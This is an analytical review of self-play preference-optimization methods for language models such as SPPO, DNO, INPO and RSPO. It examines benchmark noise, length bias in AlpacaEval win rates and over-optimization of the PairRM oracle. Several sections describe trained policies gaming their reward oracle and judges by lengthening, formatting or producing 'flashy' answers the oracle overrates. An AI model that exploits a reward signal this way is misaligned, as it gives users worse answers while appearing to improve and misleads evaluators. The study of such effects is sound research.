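The gains over a starting model are much larger than the 3.9-point yardstick. SPPO's published gains were 11.4 and 15.9 points, and DNO gained 13.6 and 11.7 in Tsai and colleagues' runs. Four of the eight margins between methods are below 3.9 points. Three of the larger margins compare a new result with SPPO's published score, so they also include any difference in how two groups ran the test. INPO's 9.8-point lead over SPPO is the clearest because one group trained and tested both models, but that group had tuned INPO more carefully. From the stronger starting model, INPO's lead was only 2.6 points.

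The other judge-based tests are no better at separating the methods. On Arena-Hard, the pooled standard deviation is about 2.3 points, excluding an INPO configuration that collapsed, so the same threshold is 6.4 points. INPO's lead over SPPO when starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 4.6 points, which is below that threshold. On MT-Bench, the standard deviations were mostly between 0.05 and 0.14, so SPPO's published improvement of 0.08 is about what a change of random seed could produce.

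DENPO's lead over INPO is based on three runs of each method, so a smaller difference would be enough to distinguish them than with single runs. The threshold is 2.3 points, and the lead under GPT-4-Turbo is 2.1. Nan and colleagues write that DENPO's standard deviations are substantially smaller than its improvements over the baselines. That is true with GPT-4o-mini as judge, where DENPO led by 4.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.0, but not with GPT-4-Turbo, where the standard deviation was 1.5 points against the 2.1-point lead.

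The comparison also uses each method's best step size. At INPO's default step size, DENPO scored slightly lower than INPO on all four of the study's measures. Its advantage appears at larger steps, where INPO's performance drops. When Nan and colleagues raised INPO's step size to two, four and eight times the default, its average LC win rate fell from 45.81 to 44.15, 39.61 and 26.77, which is below the untrained model's. DENPO's robustness to step size helps anyone who can't search for the best value. But the eightfold increase lowered INPO's win rate by 19 points, so a comparison that tunes one method and leaves the other at a poor setting could produce any margin in the table.

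## How much of the win-rate gain comes from longer answers?

SPPO and DNO both make a model's answers longer, and the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0 tends to choose long answers. The benchmark's length correction removes about 30% of the raw gain for SPPO on Mistral and 34% for DNO, but only 8% for SPPO on Llama-3, so most of the reported gain remains. However, the correction is much less reliable for the very long answers in the DNO re-implementation.

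### Why length pays, and how training picks it up

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the judge's preference for longer answers by changing only the instructions given to the model under test. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, 50% by construction, fell to 22.9% when the model was asked to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. Switching between these one-sentence instructions moved the raw win rate by 41 points, more than twice what DNO gained in three iterations.

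The judge does not reward length alone. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) pasted together three copies of each GPT-4 answer, and the results lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers padded with unrelated detail also lost, while answers with more relevant detail won. Human raters similarly preferred detail, choosing GPT-4's detailed answers over its standard ones 61.6% of the time and its concise answers over the standard ones 10.8% of the time. Some of the win-rate gain from longer answers may therefore be a real improvement for readers.

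Judges differ in how much they favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge would call a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' ratings rose with length on every quality dimension it examined, though this could also be because the longer answers had better content.

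Training can make a model's answers longer if the oracle favours length. Hu and colleagues scored GPT-4's concise, standard and detailed answers with ten common reward models, and all ten ranked the detailed answers first and the concise ones last. The evidence is mixed for PairRM, the oracle in SPPO. Length control lowered the win rates of only three of the top 15 systems on the AlpacaEval leaderboard in March 2024, and all three have PairRM in their names. But when Wu and colleagues used PairRM to pick the best of 16 answers from the Mistral model before SPPO training, the chosen answers averaged 1,529 characters, shorter than the model's usual 1,676. PairRM does not always favour longer answers, so selection may explain only part of the lengthening under SPPO.

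In DNO, the gold responses can also push the policy toward longer answers. In the first iteration of Tsai and colleagues' Mistral re-run, GPT-4o's answers averaged 1,148 characters and the policy's 806. GPT-4o's answer was the winner in two thirds of the training pairs, so winners were probably longer than losers. By the second iteration, the policy's answers averaged 2,049 characters against GPT-4o's 1,253, and they kept growing, which imitating GPT-4o's length cannot explain.

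The loss may add to the effect. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) writes the difference inside the DPO loss accordingly, with $T_w$ and $T_l$ as the token counts of winner and loser:

$$\Delta = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \log \frac{\pi(y_w^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t \mid x)} - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \log \frac{\pi(y_l^t \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t \mid x)}$$

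Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.02 in the winner and 0.01 in the loser. If both answers have 200 tokens, the winner's total gain exceeds the loser's by 2, which DPO multiplies by $\beta$. The gap is 6 if the winner has 400 tokens instead, and zero if the loser does. The same improvement per token therefore counts for more when the winner is long. This bias reverses when the tokens of both answers become less likely, which DPO also allows. Summing over tokens does not by itself force answers to lengthen, and which answers are chosen as winners probably matters more.

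Later work has tried to remove the length effect during training. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changed the loss to discount verbosity and reported better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, replaced the sum over tokens with a per-token average.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

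$$q(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m(x) - \ell_b(x)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the reference model, and $\ell_m(x)$ and $\ell_b(x)$ are the lengths of their answers to prompt $x$. The model term measures one model's overall advantage over the other. In the prompt term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and the $\psi$ values let it affect the two models differently. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how much length matters in this model's comparisons. Dividing by $s$, the standard deviation of the length differences, puts them on a common scale, and the tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, and a difference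 of three becomes 0.995.

The second step sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all prompts:

$$\text{LC}(m,b) = 100\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

If a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the reference answers, and the regression has a model term of −1, a length coefficient of 0.5 and a prompt term of zero, the model's predicted win rate is 35%. Without the length term, the prediction drops to 27%, which is the length-controlled (LC) win rate.

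Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompt difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model. They also add a weak penalty that keeps $\phi_{m,b}$ small, because the correction can be manipulated. Someone could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave only its best ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to the short length of the answers. When GPT-4's answers were manipulated this way, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the LC rate was 25.9%. The penalty reduced the LC rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

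The correction works fairly well on ordinary answers. It cut the win-rate gap between GPT-4-Turbo's concise and detailed answers from 41 points to 10. It also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07.

Dubois and colleagues obtained the 0.98 figure with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and its own answers, which average 2,049 characters, as the reference. The figure may not hold with another judge or reference. It also comes from ranking models that range from very weak to very strong. A metric can rank those models almost correctly and still be inaccurate for a gap of a few points between two versions of one model, which is what the self-play papers measure.

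### What the correction removes from the gains

For SPPO on Mistral, the raw win rate rose from 14.72% to 31.02%, a gain of 16.3 points, while the LC rate rose by 11.4 points. Correcting for length removes 4.9 of the 16.3 points, or 30%. The table below shows the same calculation for the other runs. It includes IPO (identity preference optimization), a relative of DPO with a squared loss, which Wu and colleagues ran for three iterations as a baseline.

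| Run | Average answer length (characters) | Raw gain | LC gain | Share of raw gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral | 1,676 to 2,163 | 16.3 | 11.4 | 30% |
| SPPO, Llama-3 | 1,899 to 2,066 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 8% |
| Iterative DPO, Mistral (Snorkel) | 1,676 to 2,736 | 15.5 | 9.3 | 40% |
| IPO, Mistral | 1,676 to 2,760 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 62% |
| DNO | 1,174 to 2,228 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 34% |
| DNO, ten times the data | 1,174 to 2,683 | 27.4 | 22.3 | 19% |
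| DNO re-run, Llama 3.1 | 2,237 to 3,786 | 12.8 | 13.6 | None |
| DNO re-run, Mistral v0.1 | 1,375 to 7,506 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 11% |

The last two rows use GPT-4o as judge and opponent, so they are not on the same scale as the others.

Length control changes the starting score as well as the final one, so the last column does not show how much of each gain length caused. DNO's starting model wrote answers well below the reference length, so length control raised its score by 3.8 points and lowered the trained model's by 2.4. More than half of the reduction in DNO's gain therefore comes from the increase in the starting model's score.

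The share attributed to length also depends on the scale. The regression adds its terms in log-odds (the logarithm of wins over losses), not in percentage points, and on that scale the correction removes 31% of the SPPO gain on Mistral and 41% of the DNO gain. The correction also can't separate padding from useful detail. If training taught a model to include a step it used to leave out, the answer would get longer and better at once, and setting the length term to zero could remove some of that improvement too.

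Length also affects comparisons between methods. On Mistral, SPPO's raw win rate was 31.0, only 0.8 points above the 30.2 of Snorkel's iterative DPO model. Snorkel's answers were 573 characters longer. Controlling for length widens SPPO's lead to 2.1 points, so most of its published advantage over Snorkel's model comes from the correction.

In IPO's second iteration, the average answer grew from 1,693 to 2,660 characters. The raw win rate rose by 2.6 points while the LC rate fell by 2.7, so a developer who tracked only the raw rate would have thought the model was improving. But length does not fully explain differences in raw win rate, since IPO's final model wrote slightly longer answers than Snorkel's and its raw win rate was still 7.8 points lower.

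Wu and colleagues also ran iterative DPO, and its answers averaged 2,189 characters, almost the same as SPPO's 2,163, so comparing the two hardly requires a length correction. SPPO's win rate was 7.6 points higher raw and 6.2 points higher when length-controlled (LC). Average length does not explain that gap, though differences in tuning could.

### Where the correction becomes unreliable

When Tsai and colleagues re-ran DNO on Llama 3.1, answers averaged 3,281, 3,626 and 3,786 characters after the three iterations. The final median was only 2,796 characters because a small share of very long answers raised the mean, and about 5% of answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit. On Mistral, the averages were 2,424, 5,365 and 7,506 characters, the last more than five times the length before the first iteration.

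Length control lowered that last model's win rate against GPT-4o much less than one would expect, from 18.53% to 18.44%. Against GPT-4-0613, it raised the win rate slightly, from 37.85% to 38.20%.

Length may have little effect on GPT-4o's judgments, as Soumik's results suggest, or the regression may have failed to detect the effect. The regression estimates the length coefficient from differences among one model's own answers. If nearly all of them are much longer than the reference, it has few shorter answers to compare them with, and the penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$ pushes any shared advantage of length into the model term, where it counts as quality. Rambling or truncation could add to the error if it makes the longest answers lose most often, because the regression would then estimate a negative effect of length and raise the LC score to compensate. Tsai and colleagues do not report the fitted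 coefficients and did not measure truncation for Mistral, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Whatever the cause, an LC rate for this model is an extrapolation to answers far shorter than those it usually writes.

The correction can be erratic at ordinary lengths too. Against GPT-4-0613, the untrained Llama 3.1 model had a raw win rate of 62.19% and an LC rate of 49.64%, with answers averaging 2,237 characters. After ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, answers averaged 2,173 characters, but the raw rate was 54.12% and the LC rate 66.40%. DPO therefore lowered the raw rate by 8 points and raised the LC rate by 17. Length control lowered the untrained model's win rate by 12.6 points and raised the DPO model's by 12.3. Average length can't account for opposite corrections of that size, so they must come from how wins and losses were distributed across each model's longer and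 shorter answers, or from the prompt term. Tsai and colleagues warn that nobody has validated LC rates for their judge, their references or answers this long, and they say a comparison at matched length is still needed.

Hu and colleagues built such a test, called AdapAlpaca. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five 200-word length bands, up to 1,000 words, and compared each answer being tested with a reference from the same band. To check the test, they collected human and GPT-4 verdicts on answers GPT-4 wrote under three prompts. One asked for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and a "quality enhancement" prompt asked for detail, relevance and logic.

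| GPT-4 answers | Human win rate, standard reference | LC win rate | Human win rate, matched length | GPT-4 win rate, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues fault the LC rate because it differs from the human rate against the standard reference by 7 to 24 points. This comparison is unfair, since those raters could reward length and the LC rate is designed to exclude it. Human verdicts on answers of matched length are a better comparison. Against those, the LC rate is 2 points too low for detailed answers, 6 too high for concise ones and 10 too low for the quality-enhancement answers. In the last case, the regression seems to have removed real quality along with length. GPT-4's matched-length verdicts stayed within about a point of the human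 ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer into a length band may change its quality.

Neither method controls for formatting. Dubois and colleagues note that judges also favour lists, and that adding a term to a regression could account for this. In Soumik's tests, formatting mattered more than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type) to plain prose with the same content, scoring 0.40 to 0.76 on the scale used above for length. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored 0.10. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while the four biased judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik did not test GPT-4-Turbo, so the size of this bias on AlpacaEval 2.0 is unknown. Still, a model that learned to add headings and bullet points could raise its LC win rate without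 giving better information.

### Gains at nearly constant length

Matched-length comparisons have so far been run on ordinary DPO but not on SPPO or DNO. Hu and colleagues ran one on Tülu 2, a family of open chat models released with and without DPO training. DPO lengthened the answers by 39% to 45%. It raised the win rates of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points on standard AlpacaEval, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points at matched length. Between 68% and 84% of the gain therefore remained, and length control leaves a similar share of the gain in the main SPPO and DNO results. But SPPO and DNO train on fresh answers from the policy, so the Tülu 2 comparison supports their gains only by analogy.

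Self-play runs in which length happened to stay level give more direct evidence. Wu and colleagues tested a version of SPPO that estimated each response's win rate from two responses instead of five. Between its first and third iterations, the average answer grew by only 13 characters, from 1,948 to 1,961, while the raw win rate rose by 4.7 points and the LC rate by 4.4. The final model's answers were about 200 characters shorter than those of standard SPPO. Its raw win rate was 2.8 points lower, but its LC rate was only 0.3 points lower, so the length correction worked well here, where answers were close in length to the reference.

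The larger DNO run by Rosset and colleagues separates the two effects even more clearly. Its first iteration more than doubled the average answer length, from 1,174 to 2,795 characters. The raw win rate rose from 7.0% to 10.7%, but the LC rate fell from 10.8% to 9.0%, so longer answers probably account for all of the apparent progress. Rosset and colleagues saw a similar jump in the answers sampled for training in their standard run, from 162 words to 671, before a drop to 361. They call the spike wasted computation in pursuit of a spurious signal. Over the next five iterations of the larger run, however, the average length stayed between about 2,500 and 3,000 characters and ended at 2,683, slightly lower than after the first iteration, while the raw win rate climbed from 10.7% to 34.4%. Greater average length can't explain that 23.7-point gain, though formatting or a closer match to the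 judge's preferences could account for some of it.

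## Did training overfit the preference oracle?

SPPO showed little sign of overfitting its oracle in the three iterations that Wu and colleagues ran, since its length-controlled (LC) win rate with an outside judge rose with each iteration. But the same recipe deteriorated when *RSPO* continued it to a ninth iteration, and IPO, trained against the same oracle, got worse from its second iteration on. SPPO is the best test of overfitting because SPIN has no preference oracle and DNO's oracle was also its judge.

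### How a policy can win the game and get worse

A reward model approximates human judgment imperfectly, so a policy trained hard against it eventually produces answers that the model scores too highly. Replacing the score with a game does not prevent this over-optimization, because the win probabilities that define the Nash equilibrium come from the oracle rather than from people. A policy can therefore reach the equilibrium exactly and still lose most comparisons that people judge.

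Suppose a model writes three kinds of answers: careful, plain and flashy (confident but lacking substance). The oracle's judgments of careful and plain answers match people's, but it overrates flashy ones.

| Comparison | First answer wins, according to people | First answer wins, according to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Careful against plain | 70% | 70% |
| Careful against flashy | 80% | 40% |
| Plain against flashy | 70% | 40% |

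The starting model writes 30% careful, 65% plain and 5% flashy answers. Applying the game's exponential update with a step size of 5 gives the following.

| Round | Careful / plain / flashy | Win rate against starting model, oracle | Win rate against starting model, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 / 65 / 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75 / 10 / 15 | 60% | 57% |
| 6 | 56 / 1 / 43 | 61% | 48% |
| Equilibrium | 0 / 0 / 100 | 60% | 28% |

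Careful answers spread first because most competing answers are plain, and the oracle correctly rates careful answers above plain ones. Once most answers are careful, flashy answers have the highest win rate under the oracle and replace them. In every round, the oracle rates the new policy above the previous one. Its ratings don't show that training should stop at round 3, so only an outside measure can reveal the decline.

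### PairRM as oracle and as judge

PairRM builds on DeBERTa-V3, a model that encodes text instead of generating it, and was trained on human preferences between answers. Wu and colleagues adopted PairRM from Snorkel's recipe as a compromise between accuracy and efficiency. They give no accuracy figure but cite benchmarks such as Auto-J on which PairRM beats most reward models based on language models and roughly matches UltraRM-13B, which is about 30 times its size.

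PairRM reads the two answers one after the other. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind INPO, point out that the predictions of such models depend on which answer comes first, even after training on shuffled pairs. The predicted probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A therefore may not add up to one, although the game assumes they do.

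Wu and colleagues used PairRM both to label SPPO's training pairs and to choose its training settings, based on PairRM's preferences on held-out prompts. Held-out prompts can show that a policy has memorized its training prompts, but they can't reveal a systematic error in PairRM, which will make the same error on new prompts. Choosing settings this way may even favor those that exploit the error most. Wu and colleagues tuned their own DPO and IPO baselines the same way, so the comparison between methods is at least even-handed.

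They also used PairRM to judge the finished models against one another. For DPO, IPO and SPPO alike, PairRM rated each new iteration above the last. SPPO beat IPO in the first two iterations, but IPO won in the third. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo is the judge, the final order is the reverse, with an LC win rate of 28.53 for SPPO and 20.06 for IPO. IPO's rate had fallen steadily from 23.78 to 21.08 to 20.06 while PairRM registered nothing but progress. That is over-optimization as the example describes it. (The text of the SPPO paper gives IPO's rate as 25.45, which matches none of the iterations in its own results table. SPPO leads on either figure.)

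Wu and colleagues think that IPO exploited a bias toward long answers in PairRM, and that SPPO's update rule protected SPPO from doing the same. The length bias is an incomplete explanation at best, because when PairRM picked from 16 answers by the same model, its picks were shorter than average for both the untrained model and Snorkel's, and only 11 characters longer than average for SPPO's. IPO may still have found a kind of long answer that those models rarely write. The reversal shows that SPPO exploited PairRM less than IPO did, but it doesn't show whether SPPO avoided exploiting it entirely.

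### What the best-of-16 test can detect

Wu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the best-of-16 experiment. For each AlpacaEval prompt, the model generated 16 answers, PairRM picked one, and GPT-4-Turbo judged it. If training had already extracted all of PairRM's useful signal about quality and left only its errors to exploit, picking by PairRM should no longer help. It still helped, so they infer that SPPO had not over-optimized.

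| Model | LC win rate, one answer | LC win rate, best of 16 | Gain in points | Odds of winning multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.11 | 22.45 | 5.34 | 1.40 |
| Snorkel's iterative DPO | 26.39 | 29.97 | 3.58 | 1.19 |
| SPPO, iteration 1 | 24.79 | 28.71 | 3.92 | 1.22 |
| SPPO, iteration 2 | 26.89 | 31.23 | 4.34 | 1.23 |
| SPPO, iteration 3 | 28.53 | 32.13 | 3.60 | 1.19 |

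The inference does not hold as it stands. Best-of-16 compares answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt, so a fault shared by all 16 doesn't affect which one is picked. At the equilibrium of the example above, every answer is flashy. An oracle could still pick the most accurate of 16 flashy answers and so raise the win rate, even though training had made the model much worse. The test therefore measures whether PairRM can still rank the policy's answers against each other, not whether the policy as a whole has moved toward answers that PairRM overrates, which is what over-optimization means here.

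Wu and colleagues also report no best-of-16 result for IPO, the only method in their experiments that clearly over-optimized. If choosing among IPO's responses with PairRM had stopped helping, we would know that the test can detect over-optimization. Without such a case, passing the test is weak evidence that a method did not over-optimize.

The benefit of selection shrank with training. Using PairRM to pick among 16 answers raised the odds of winning by 40% for the untrained model and by 19% for the final SPPO model. Partial over-optimization would produce that pattern, but so would less variety among the trained model's answers. With 805 prompts, some of the difference may also be chance.

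The ordinary scores are better evidence for the same conclusion. Up to the third iteration, SPPO's LC win rate from the outside judge rose along with its rating from PairRM, the oracle.

### More iterations, and a penalty for leaving the starting model

Three iterations may simply be too few for the problem to appear. *RSPO* ran SPPO on Mistral for nine and then tested a remedy, adding a penalty to the SPPO loss:

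$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RSPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} + \lambda\, R(\pi, \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the starting model, and $R$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from it. SPPO instead measures each update from the previous policy, so many small updates can move the policy far from $\mu$. PairRM is more likely to misjudge answers unlike those the starting model writes, and the penalty discourages such answers.

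*RSPO* tried several measures of the policy's distance from the starting model. Reverse KL divergence averages $\log(\pi/\mu)$ over the policy's answers and is large when the policy often gives answers that are rare under the starting model. Forward KL averages $\log(\mu/\pi)$ over the starting model's answers and is large when the policy rarely gives those answers. The best Mistral result combined the two, with weights of 0.5 on reverse KL and 0.1 on forward KL.

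| Iteration | SPPO, published LC | SPPO re-run, LC / raw | Reverse KL penalty, LC | Both penalties, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.79 | 26.36 / 24.04 | 25.52 | 23.16 |
| 2 | 26.89 | 28.38 / 27.43 | 32.26 | 27.91 |
| 3 | 28.53 | 29.17 / 29.75 | 34.21 | 35.44 |
| 4 | – | 28.45 / 30.20 | – | – |
| 5 | – | 27.93 / 30.11 | – | – |
| 6 | – | 28.03 / 30.99 | – | – |
| 7 | – | 25.46 / 28.25 | – | – |
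| 8 | – | 22.94 / 28.26 | – | – |
| 9 | – | 24.47 / 28.57 | – | – |

*RSPO* ran only the longer SPPO series and the penalized versions itself.

In its main text, *RSPO* treats the decline up to the fifth iteration as a sign of over-optimization. That decline is only 1.2 points, and two runs of the same method can easily differ by more than that. The raw win rate also rose slightly over the same iterations. The later drop is stronger evidence of over-optimization, since by the eighth iteration the LC rate was 6.2 points below its peak, though still above the starting model's 17.11.

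Even so, over-optimization is only one possible cause, and *RSPO* calls it a hypothesis. Over-optimization means that PairRM's score keeps rising while quality falls, but *RSPO* does not report PairRM's score at each iteration. Wu and colleagues' 60,000 prompts last for three iterations, so a longer run has to reuse them, and some of the damage may come from that repetition.

The penalized runs pulled ahead of SPPO in the second and third iterations, while SPPO was still improving, so preventing a later collapse can't explain their lead. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, PairRM also preferred the penalized model to SPPO's third iteration 57% of the time. If the penalty had worked by curbing the exploitation of PairRM, it should have lowered the policy's win rate under PairRM. The policy did better with both judges, which suggests that the penalty mainly made training more effective.

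The penalized model scored 0.719 overall on ArmoRM, a separate reward model not used in training, barely above SPPO's 0.716. Snorkel's model scored 0.706. The AlpacaEval lead of almost seven points was therefore not clearly matched on the only other automatic measure of quality that *RSPO* applied to the same answers on UltraFeedback. The penalized model did give more varied answers. Its self-BLEU, which measures overlap among a model's answers to one prompt, fell from 0.747 to 0.714 over three iterations, while SPPO's rose slightly from 0.751 to 0.758.

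The choice of penalty matters a good deal. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *RSPO*'s lead over SPPO came from reverse KL, while forward KL alone scored below SPPO's published result, at 36.80 or 36.64 depending on its weight. On Gemma-2-2B, the best penalty added 1.3 points. On Mistral, reducing the forward KL weight from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the final score from 35.44 to 32.24. *RSPO* compares these settings by their AlpacaEval results, which gives the best setting some advantage over a baseline that wasn't tuned this way.

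*RSPO* also includes a toy game in which the oracle's equilibrium differs from the true one, and a penalty moves the players closer to the true equilibrium. The game places the reference point and the oracle's equilibrium on opposite sides of the true equilibrium, so a moderate pull back toward the reference is bound to help. This shows how a penalty could work if the starting model errs in the opposite direction from the oracle, but nobody has established that Mistral and PairRM err in opposite directions.

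### Confident verdicts on similar answers

S-SPPO, from June 2026, traces SPPO's problems to a more specific error, PairRM's overconfidence when comparing answers with similar meanings. Chen and colleagues used a small text encoder to measure how similar in meaning the winner and loser of each training pair were, and compared this with PairRM's confidence, measured as the distance of the estimated win rate from one half. PairRM was often highly confident even when similarity exceeded 0.9 out of 1. Two other encoders gave similar results. Because SPPO treats the estimated win rate as a target, it pushes hard to separate answers that may be equally good.

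These plots are weaker evidence of PairRM's errors than they appear. This kind of encoder captures the gist of a text, and two answers can have the same gist even when only one is correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for mathematics and code, where a single minus sign can reverse the result. SPPO also trains on the highest- and lowest-rated of five answers, so the pairs over-represent large margins by design. Showing that PairRM's confident verdicts were wrong would require human judgments of the same pairs.

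The remedy has two parts. The first shrinks the target toward one half as the similarity $S$ between winner and loser rises:

$$\hat P_c = \tfrac12 + (1-S)\left(\hat P - \tfrac12\right)$$

If PairRM puts a response's win rate at 0.9 and the similarity is also 0.9, the target becomes 0.54. This adjustment can weaken a correct signal but never reverse it. The second part adds a loss term that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the winning and losing responses.

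Chen and colleagues' evidence that standard SPPO is unstable comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Over three iterations, its score fell from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench and from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard. They call the Arena-Hard decline a severe collapse, but Nan and colleagues' experiments imply that the standard deviation between repeated runs on that benchmark is about twice as large as this drop. The MT-Bench drop is also within the usual variation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the same three models improved with each iteration.

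The size of S-SPPO's advantage depends on which baseline score it is compared with. Chen and colleagues used two configurations of the AlpacaEval judge. For the older one, they copied SPPO's scores from Wu and colleagues. For the newer one, they re-scored the SPPO models that Wu and colleagues had released, without retraining SPPO.

| Starting model | Judge configuration | SPPO, LC | S-SPPO, LC | Margin | Source of SPPO score |
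|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Older | 28.53 | 30.84 | 2.3 | Copied |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Newer | 34.90 | 36.13 | 1.2 | Released model re-scored |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Older | 38.77 | 40.95 | 2.2 | Copied |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Newer | 44.79 | 47.46 | 2.7 | Released model re-scored |

The earlier table of claimed margins compares 47.46 with the published 38.77, a lead of 8.7 points, but the two scores come from different judge configurations. In like-for-like comparisons, every margin is below the 3.9-point yardstick for single runs. The DPO and IPO baselines also need care, because Chen and colleagues write that they implemented both, yet the scores they list match Wu and colleagues' to the second decimal.

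On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, shrinking the targets alone, which is the part of the remedy that addresses PairRM's overconfidence, raised the final LC rate from 44.79 to 46.16. Pushing the representations apart alone raised it to 45.20. The baseline is again the released SPPO model, so even these small gains include the effects of anything else that differed between the two groups' training runs. PairRM may well be overconfident about similar answers, but these experiments give little reason to think that this hurts SPPO's performance much.

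### Changing the oracle

If SPPO's gains came from quirks of PairRM, a different oracle should reduce them or change which methods look best. Zhang and colleagues trained SPPO from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four other oracles. Two were Bradley–Terry reward models with two and eight billion parameters. The other two, of the same sizes, were general preference models (GPMs), which represent each answer as a vector and compare the vectors in a way that allows cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. On small test sets built to contain cycles, a GPM predicted every preference correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted 50% to 63% correctly.

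The study also used each oracle to train models with a second method, GPO (general preference optimization), which closely resembles SPPO but aims at the average log-odds of winning instead of the average probability. Yue Wu and Quanquan Gu worked on both this study and SPPO, so the study is not an outside test. The table gives each oracle's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and the trained models' LC win rates from two judges after three iterations. GPM accuracy varied with the size of the vectors.

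| Oracle | RewardBench accuracy | SPPO / GPO, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | SPPO / GPO, GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 74.9 | 40.01 / 42.21 | 66.81 / 71.75 |
| GPM, 2B | 80.3–82.3 | 36.06 / 37.74 | 60.77 / 64.52 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 90.6 | 42.55 / 40.37 | 63.71 / 62.63 |
| GPM, 8B | 91.4–91.9 | 39.45 / 38.98 | 61.64 / 62.51 |

SPPO improved on the starting model with every oracle. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, it gained between 13.0 and 19.5 points from a starting score of 23.07. The published gain with PairRM, 15.85 points, falls in the middle of that range, although PairRM is by far the smallest of the five oracles. A model can learn what AlpacaEval rewards from several differently built oracles, so PairRM's particular errors can't explain most of the improvement.

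The order of the two methods changed with the oracle, so a study with only one oracle could have favored either. Zhang and colleagues write that GPO consistently outperforms SPPO, but after three iterations with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPO led only with the two smaller oracles, and SPPO led with the two larger ones. The differences ranged from 0.5 to 2.2 points, so the safest reading is that neither method is reliably better. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, GPO won with three of the four oracles, by up to 4.9 points.

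A more accurate oracle did not reliably produce a better policy. The GPMs scored higher on RewardBench than Bradley–Terry models of the same size. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the policies trained with them also had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons (two methods, two sizes and three iterations). But when win rates were corrected for length, the Bradley–Terry policies did better in 10 of the 12. The study therefore offers little support for the original argument for moving from scores to games, that an oracle able to represent cyclic preferences leads to better answers.

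*RSPO* found a larger benefit from a better oracle. Its own penalized method scored 43.66 on Llama-3 with PairRM, and it reports that SPPO without a penalty did about as well when trained with an eight-billion-parameter GPM. Zhang and colleagues got only 39.45 from SPPO with the same kind of oracle, so the larger benefit has not yet been replicated.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, performance deteriorated most with the most accurate oracle, the larger GPM. Between the second and third iterations of GPO with this oracle, the LC rate fell from 40.81 to 38.98 and the average answer grew by about half. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.13 to 7.54, a drop several times the usual variation between runs, which left it well below the starting model's 8.03. SPPO with the same oracle finished at 8.12. GPO's training target is based on log-odds, which can be far larger than a probability, so a confident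 preference judgment can change the policy much more. This may be why GPO deteriorated and SPPO did not.

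## What does a win rate show when the judge also supplied the training signal?

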